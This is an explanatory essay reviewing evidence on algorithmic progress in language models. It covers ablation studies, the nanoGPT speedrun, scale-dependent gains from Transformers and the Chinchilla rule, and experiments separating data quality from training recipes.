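*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that researchers have already learned much of what they can from existing data. It recommends experiments that control which algorithms and training data each model uses, and tests of whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Experiments can have their own errors, such as poorly tuned baselines. Few organisations can afford to test a method at the scale of the leading models, because doing so takes as much compute as training one of them.

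## What single innovations contribute

An ablation measures the contribution of one component. A researcher takes a modern training recipe, replaces one part with its older version, retrains the model and compares the compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. If the modern recipe needs 10^18 FLOP and the altered one needs 1.5 × 10^18, the newer part has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. Everything else stays the same, so the selection bias in published models does not arise. But each result applies only to the recipe, model size and loss the researcher chose.

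### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | after each block → before it | 1.87× |
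| Optimizer | turns errors into parameter updates | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding | marks where each token stands in the passage | sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | lets a layer compute more than weighted sums | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalization | as above | LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | changes the size of updates during training | three common schedules | under 1.05× |

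Every gain is below 2, but these models are very weak. A loss of 5.3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% for the correct next token. Gains can also depend on the set-up. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with passage length, and they used passages of only 128 tokens.

They did not ablate mixture-of-experts models, because the routing is hard to get working at small scale. They estimated the gain at about 2× based on other researchers' comparisons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests 3×, to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

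*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher range of 7× to 11×. The upper figure comes from dividing the 30.84 million GPU-hours spent on Llama 3.1 405B by DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million. This attributes the whole gap to one component, although the models differ in other ways and were trained on different chips. The lower figure comes from an early mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary Transformer with the same FLOP per token.

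### Why the gains do not multiply

If innovations were independent, gains of 2× and 3× would combine to 6×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting the activation function, positional encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule to older versions in a "retro" Transformer. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. The modern Transformer was 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7×. The LSTM comparison includes the same four changes, and both products are about 2.7 times too high, so the whole discrepancy comes from those changes.

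The parts of a modern training recipe may be suited to each other, so replacing one with its older equivalent could make the newer part look more valuable than it is. The older part might do worse there than it did in its original recipe, just as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

The measured gain from an innovation can depend on whether the experiment removes it from a new recipe or adds it to an old one. Suppose a recipe with new parts A and B needs 1 unit of compute, and reverting A, B or both raises this to 2 units because each part is useless without the other. Ablations that revert one part at a time give a gain of 2× for each. Multiplying these gives 4×, but the true combined gain is 2×. Adding A or B alone to the old recipe would give no gain.

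Sanderson and colleagues added innovations to an older recipe and found that their gains overlapped little. In the smaller model, multiplying the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention gives 3.65×, and the measured gain from using all three together was 3.48×. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×.

The size of the overlap in the retro experiment is also uncertain. The 1.33× estimate comes from scaling curves fitted to models of several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7× from individual training runs, which are probably the fairer comparison with the separate ablations. By that estimate, the product of 3.55× is too high by a factor of only about 1.3.

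### Innovations that help without more compute

An innovation might help only in large training runs. Sanderson and colleagues call such innovations compute-dependent, and those that help at any scale compute-independent. To test the distinction, they trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each innovation's gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took by the number the altered model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the altered model never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target.

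| Addition to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, and in sparse attention each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Both made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues took this to confirm that the two innovations are compute-dependent.

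The data support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent gains less well than this suggests. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so its measured gain of 1.06× suggests that chance alone can produce an error of several percent. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank in the larger model, where their combined gain was almost half as large. Two model sizes are too few to project a trend, but the results give no reason to expect the same gain at every scale.

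The two lowest figures for the larger model also conflict with the published losses. Sparse attention reached 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the baseline's 3.542. By the researchers' definition, each should have a gain of at least 1×.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting access to advanced chips would slow progress but not stop it. Their experiments show that known innovations can help developers of small models, but they don't show whether such developers could discover new ones.

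### The compute needed to discover an innovation

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine innovations, such as ways to divide a model between many chips, required negligible compute, although some needed a lot of hardware to test.

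Barnett then estimated that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This conclusion fits past innovations better than recent ones. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's method as quoted by Gundlach. Seven of the eight innovations that Barnett dates to 2024 took more than 30 times that amount.

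His figures omit failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute used. But researchers under a compute cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they might need less compute.

Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whatever its gain, so losing half the list could mean losing almost none of the progress or most of it. The cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the Transformer but excluded the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, which took about 10^23 FLOP. Barnett suggests combining his estimates of the compute used to develop each innovation with compute-equivalent gains, which would show how large each gain was relative to the compute used to find it.

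### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a record of many small improvements in methods for the same task. Jordan, who also set the CIFAR-10 records, founded it in 2024. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model. Entries in the main track have used about 124 million active parameters per token.

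According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction. In June 2026, an AI system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed on Backlist (2026), or to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Either figure brings the total reduction to about 35-fold.

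METR classified the records up to March by where the main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

Each factor is the improvement over the previous record, so these factors multiply to roughly the total, unlike the gains from ablations. The credit for an idea still depends on when it was added, because an earlier record may already include part of its benefit.

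Simple changes produced most of the gain. METR attributes about 21× to ideas it judged shallow or moderate, which leaves about 1.5× for deeper ones. Switching to a newly released attention library gave a 30% speedup, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that upgrading the PyTorch software gave 9%. The deeper ideas include Muon, an optimizer later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

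METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the time again would cost about $170,000, and more if improvements become harder to find.

### Two rates from one contest

A 31-fold reduction in 22 months equals about 6.5× a year. Gundlach gets 1.6× because he spreads a gain of about 30× over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. The longer period is better for measuring research progress, since the first 20 records came mostly from applying already-published techniques. The faster rate shows how quickly a group of enthusiasts can adopt such techniques.

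Gundlach's rate implies a gain of 6.77× from 2019 to 2023, but his team's experiments predict only 2.85×. He suggests that some contest innovations don't work in larger models and that contestants have tuned their programs too closely to the benchmark. He also thinks his team's experiments probably missed some innovations.

The contest measures time rather than FLOP, the quantity used to measure algorithmic progress. Gundlach had AI systems estimate the FLOP for each record and attributes only about 1.1× of the speedup to anything other than reduced FLOP. That seems low, because the PyTorch upgrade alone accounts for almost as much. A contributor's rough list of savings in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also attributes 9 of 28 seconds to engineering rather than machine learning. One possible explanation is that some new methods need fewer FLOP but use the chips less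 efficiently, which would offset part of the engineering gains.

### Tricks that work at one size

Because the contest fixes the target, the hardware and roughly the model size, a contestant can win with settings that suit only this model. Gundlach gives specific learning-rate adjustments as an example. Such settings are improvements under the contest's rules, but counting them as general progress would overstate what larger developers gain.

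Jordan has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though, the combined gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million parameters. According to Willison (2026), Karpathy also took many improvements from the speedrun for nanochat, his low-cost program for training a model that matches the largest GPT-2. But even 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* expresses no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale.

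A contest's rules can discourage tricks that work at only one model size. According to Mintlify, Nanochat's leaderboard accepts only changes that work across models of different depths. Contestants therefore have to test their ideas at several sizes, which takes more compute but makes the gains more informative.

### Poorly tuned baselines

An old method can look inefficient because nobody chose good settings for it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every parameter, while Adam adjusts the update size for each one. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) that found only a very small gap between the two with the right settings.

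Gundlach and colleagues measured the 1.67× gain for AdamW, a variant of Adam, using settings recommended in that work, including small batches of 64 passages. SGD was still less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches larger than 128. Part of Adam's value may therefore be that it works over a wider range of settings, which a comparison at the best settings doesn't measure.

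Their LSTM shows how much a single setting can matter. Earlier researchers recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. On a large collection of web text, where overfitting is less of a risk, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. Given the study's irreducible loss of 1.9 and its slope for LSTMs, this difference is equivalent to about 8 times the compute. If the researchers had kept dropout, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have looked much larger.

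AI agents can keep finding improvements when they search for longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that, in a version of the speedrun focused on the optimizer, an agent running Claude Fable 5 cut the training steps needed to 3,010 after 24 hours of searching and eventually to 2,726. Prime Intellect found that such agents were good at searching for settings and combining known methods but struggled to produce new ideas.

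Giving each method the same number of tuning runs makes a comparison fairer, but methods that developers already understand well still have an advantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gaps they measured, or even change how quickly an LSTM improves with compute.

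## Gains that grow with scale

The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models accounted for less than a 10-fold gain over LSTMs. With published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers added, the total was still below 100-fold. The estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* is about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If so, experiments on small models would miss most of the value of those innovations.

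### Why the gain grows

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^−α and the new method's is bC^−β, where C is training compute. If the gain is f(C), the new method matches an old run of C FLOP by using C/f(C):

aC^−α = b × (C/f(C))^−β

Solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper slope (β > α), the gain grows with compute. The table assumes α/β is 0.8 and the gain is 5 at 10^17 FLOP.

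| Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 2 × 10^16 FLOP | 5× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 8 × 10^17 FLOP | 13× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^20 FLOP | 50× |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 200× |

If developers switch to the new method once and then only add compute, at 4× a year, their efficiency relative to the old method appears to rise by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 1.3, each year. A researcher could record this as steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented a new method since the switch.

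The apparent rate is higher if C is the new model's compute. The gain then grows as C^(β/α − 1), or C^0.25 here, which is about 1.4× a year. A run of 10^22 FLOP with the new method would have a gain of about 130 instead of 50. Gundlach and colleagues' reported totals use this definition of C, since their fitted curves reproduce the totals only under it.

A gain can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small budgets but hurt at large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

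### The slopes for LSTMs and Transformers

To measure the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each type of model, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, then used the results to set the rate for the full runs. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

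They then took the lowest loss that any model of each type had reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to what remained. The "retro" Transformer is the version with four older components.

| Model type | Coefficient (a or b) | Slope (α or β) | Fall in reducible loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
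| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The modern Transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29× as reducible loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

They compare this with a 60× gain that they attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That paper's central estimates were below 10×, so the results agree less closely than they appear to.

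Translation results provide a separate check at a larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues used figures from the original Transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20× to 50×. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that had taken 1.2 × 10^21. But the last system was an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models. Ensembles use much more compute for a modest improvement, so the comparison probably overstates the Transformer's gain.

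The slopes of the two Transformers are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements between them as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between training with SGD and AdamW. But the small difference between the Transformers' published slopes would still roughly double the modern one's advantage over the retro one between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

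The second change whose gains grow with scale is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens, while the Chinchilla rule increases both by roughly the same factor. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, the treatment of some parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

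Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling law is correct, found the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and worked out the least compute that could reach the same loss. The table applies their formulas.

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter | Gain from switching to the best split |
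|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 560 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 23 | 1.0× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.8 | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.9 | 3.7× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 | 18× |

Kaplan's rule is nearly optimal around 10^19 FLOP, and it wastes more compute the further a training run is from that scale in either direction. This may explain why the mistake in the rule lasted until 2022. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

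The result depends on the constants in the scaling law. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 2.4× instead of 3.7×.

The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what rule the developers used. Gopher's developers did not follow it closely. For Gopher's budget of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule gives about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, but the model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the same scaling law, this split used about 4 times as much compute as necessary, and following Kaplan's rule would have used about 13 times as much as necessary.

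### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these estimates at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
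| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. If one change gave 100× and another 10×, the total would be 1,000×, and the first change would account for two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their slopes could explain the difference.

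Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6,930× in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, about twice the figure in the current version of the study. The abstract attributes close to 90% of the logarithmic gain to scale-dependent changes, so that share has changed less between versions than the total.

Progress looks much slower for small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained far more from new algorithms than developers with small ones.

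The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total to about 12,000×.

### Progress relative to a reference

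The choice of reference algorithm always affects the size of a gain, but it affects how fast the gain grows only when the curves have different slopes.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2×. Someone could therefore keep measuring rapid progress against an old reference while developers made no progress relative to current methods.

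Either reference algorithm can give correct predictions if the slope comes from the same algorithm. Suppose that training compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute grows by 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7×, which gives a 12% fall in reducible loss at the LSTM slope of 0.067. Measured against dense Transformers, effective compute grows by only 4.1×, but the steeper slope of 0.093 also gives a fall of about 12%.

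A forecaster who combined the 6.7× growth with the Transformer's slope would predict a 16% fall. That prediction counts the Transformer's advantage twice, once as algorithmic progress and again as a steeper response to compute. The mistake is easy to make because the efficiency gain and the scaling law often come from different papers.

### A long extrapolation from small models

Ho accepts part of the argument in his February 2026 post for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so he notes that if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. That seems hard to explain given how similar the two designs are. He thinks scale-dependent gains and better data help to explain such high estimates, but he isn't sure they are enough to explain them fully.

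Ho's main objection is that the study extrapolates too far. The version he discusses used experiments below 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, to estimate gains at 10^23. The difference in slope could change with scale. Ho understands from Gundlach that the team had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer than Ho's figures suggest. According to the reconstruction, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match the loss of a compute-optimal retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That comes to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 10 million times the compute used in the largest LSTM experiments. Nobody knows whether an LSTM would keep improving at the same rate over that range, or whether it could reach that loss at all.

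Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the gap between the slopes. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value and made the gap 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the slope without fixing the loss at that point, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. If the slopes really differ, this finding is therefore much better supported than the estimate of 3,360×.

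The evidence for that difference comes mainly from one single-layer LSTM design. This choice was reasonable, since a two-layer version performed worse at every size, but the team did not test newer variants such as xLSTM. The training method also let the LSTM learn from its errors only 32 tokens back, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of each passage. The 32-token limit came from earlier LSTM research but may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage.

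Other studies disagree about whether architecture affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech, and several that found little difference between architectures or optimizers. The speech result makes it less likely that the difference Gundlach and colleagues found is an accident of their set-up. An LSTM experiment at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would be a much better test, and would still cost far less than training a leading model.

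The study also does not cover data experiments, post-training, or innovations after 2023. These omissions matter more for recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent pretraining methods cannot easily explain.

Post-training may also work better at scale, but the evidence is indirect. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Several studies also found that small models plateau at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought knows of no study that measures how the compute-equivalent gain of this training changes with scale.

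### What developers invented after the Transformer

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He roughly estimates 3× from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× from the smaller changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× from innovations they left out. He counts data, longer passages and post-training separately, so he isn't claiming that compute alone improved models.

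One commenter replied that published descriptions of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 include many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and estimated the gain from the Muon optimizer alone at about 2×. One of the researchers answered that the study was meant to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. The study therefore can't support Byrnes's estimate for later years, which depends on his own guesses about the missing innovations.

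Another commenter questioned whether the 8-month halving time includes the Transformer's growing advantage. The data from after 2018 include Transformers of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a statistical fit should show no progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fits the same exponents to LSTMs and Transformers. If these shared exponents are too small for Transformers, the fit underestimates the effect of compute and can attribute the difference to the passage of time.

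*Algorithmic progress in language models* reports no clear slowdown after the Transformer's release. Researchers may have kept finding improvements at a similar rate, or the Transformer's advantage may have kept growing as developers trained larger models. Comparing Transformers from different years at the same compute and on the same training data would help to separate these explanations.

### Whether growing compute shaped the inventions

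Tom Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large training runs, but they offer a reason it may not have to. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they first describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further has no effect until T grows. If AI worked like this, a developer with fixed compute would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms.

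Their alternative explanation is that researchers found methods for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small, fixed amount of compute. They also had no reason to look for methods that need far more compute than anyone had, and could not have tested them. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on what current conditions make worthwhile. If compute stayed limited, researchers might turn to small training runs and find improvements that others had overlooked.

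Forethought adds that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to recognise. A new method with a small advantage can perform worse than an old one that researchers have tuned carefully. If that advantage grows to 100-fold with more compute, even a poor implementation will outperform the old method. On this view, each increase in compute lets researchers find a new set of useful methods, so the number found at one scale is a poor guide to how many remain at the next.

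Ho is more sceptical and suspects that innovations with large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. That inference is weaker if few researchers had a reason to look, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

The nanoGPT speedrun somewhat supports their explanation, because focused work on one small model produced large gains. But contestants took many of their ideas from existing research, so the contest doesn't show how much researchers would discover if compute stopped growing everywhere.

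## Separating better data from better algorithms

The rule C = 6ND calculates training compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens, so a token from a spam page adds as many FLOP as a token from a textbook. Estimates that subtract the effect of compute from the total improvement therefore combine the benefits of better text and better algorithms. Only studies that train every model on the same text, such as the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues and the nanoGPT speedrun, exclude the effect of better data.

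### Why loss cannot compare datasets

Suppose a developer trains one model on educational web pages and another on an unfiltered crawl of the web. Each will probably have the lower loss on text like its own training data. The two kinds of text also differ in irreducible loss. Testing both models on a third text would still favour the one whose training data resembles that text more.

Researchers who compare datasets therefore use benchmarks, although a dataset can resemble a benchmark too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical applications but not perplexity. If so, the 8-month halving time, which is estimated from loss, reflects less of the benefit of better data than estimates based on capability scores do.

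### The argument that most progress comes from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) proposes splitting AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, especially between 2022 and 2024, when core training methods and architectures hardly changed. He sees few algorithmic changes with a massive effect in recent years, mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training. Both depend heavily on the data.

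His most specific evidence is a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. But a larger dataset also takes more compute to train on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

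Millidge compares models' rising test scores to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Models do better on tests partly because developers train them on material more like the tests. Llama 2 might still know more than newer models about things nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. These sums show that companies value the data, but they don't measure how much compute it saves.

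Millidge calls his argument "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Comparing existing models cannot settle the question because they usually differ in both design and data. In the LessWrong discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one commenter notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter presents this as a gain without distillation or synthetic data. The reply is that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gain just as well as DeepMind's unpublished know-how.

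### Different datasets, one training recipe

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of data alone by fixing the training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varying only the text. Their raw material was 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored the models on 53 tests, including a core set of 22 on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

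Four well-known older datasets gave similar results at the 7-billion-parameter scale, with core scores from 34.2 to 36.9. Stricter filtering made a bigger difference. The best method used a simple classifier to keep the 10% of documents that most resembled a set of good examples. The core score was 41.0 when the examples were instruction-style text and popular explanations from Reddit, but only 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia.

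The table compares models with about 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues built the DCLM-Baseline dataset with this classifier. FineWeb-Edu is another public dataset, filtered for educational content.

| Training data | Tokens | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
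| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |
| Llama 2's private data | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8% |

DCLM-Baseline gave better results than FineWeb-Edu with half the tokens, so its compute-equivalent gain over FineWeb-Edu was more than 2. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline also roughly matched Llama 2 on the core tests, and beat it on MMLU, with a seventh of the compute. The Llama 2 comparison isolates the effect of the data less well, because Meta used its own training recipe.

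Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The training data could still give a subtler advantage, since a classifier that scores clear questions and answers highly may select text that resembles the tests without copying them.

The datasets also ranked similarly at different scales. Scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the 7-billion-parameter scale, which took nearly 300 times as much compute. The size of the gains could still change with scale.

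Gundlach and colleagues read these results as evidence that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, though they credit DCLM-Baseline with a 10× gain. DCLM-Baseline was published in 2024, which helps explain why they put the gain from data at no more than 3× in their study of progress up to 2023.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of the experiment Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and was filtered with a classifier trained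 to predict which text improves a model.

They trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Loss is a sound measure here because they compared only models trained on the same text. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They measured each gain by comparing the compute that the old and new versions needed to reach the same score.

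| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |
| Product of the separate gains | 44× | 1.88× |

The total for both together follows from the yearly rate, which Patel and Han calculated directly from the 2019 and 2025 pairs.

The 12-fold gain must come mainly from the content of the text, because the older dataset, OpenWebText, was large enough for the experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

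Progress from year to year was less steady than the totals suggest. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it did better at the smaller budgets and had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark.

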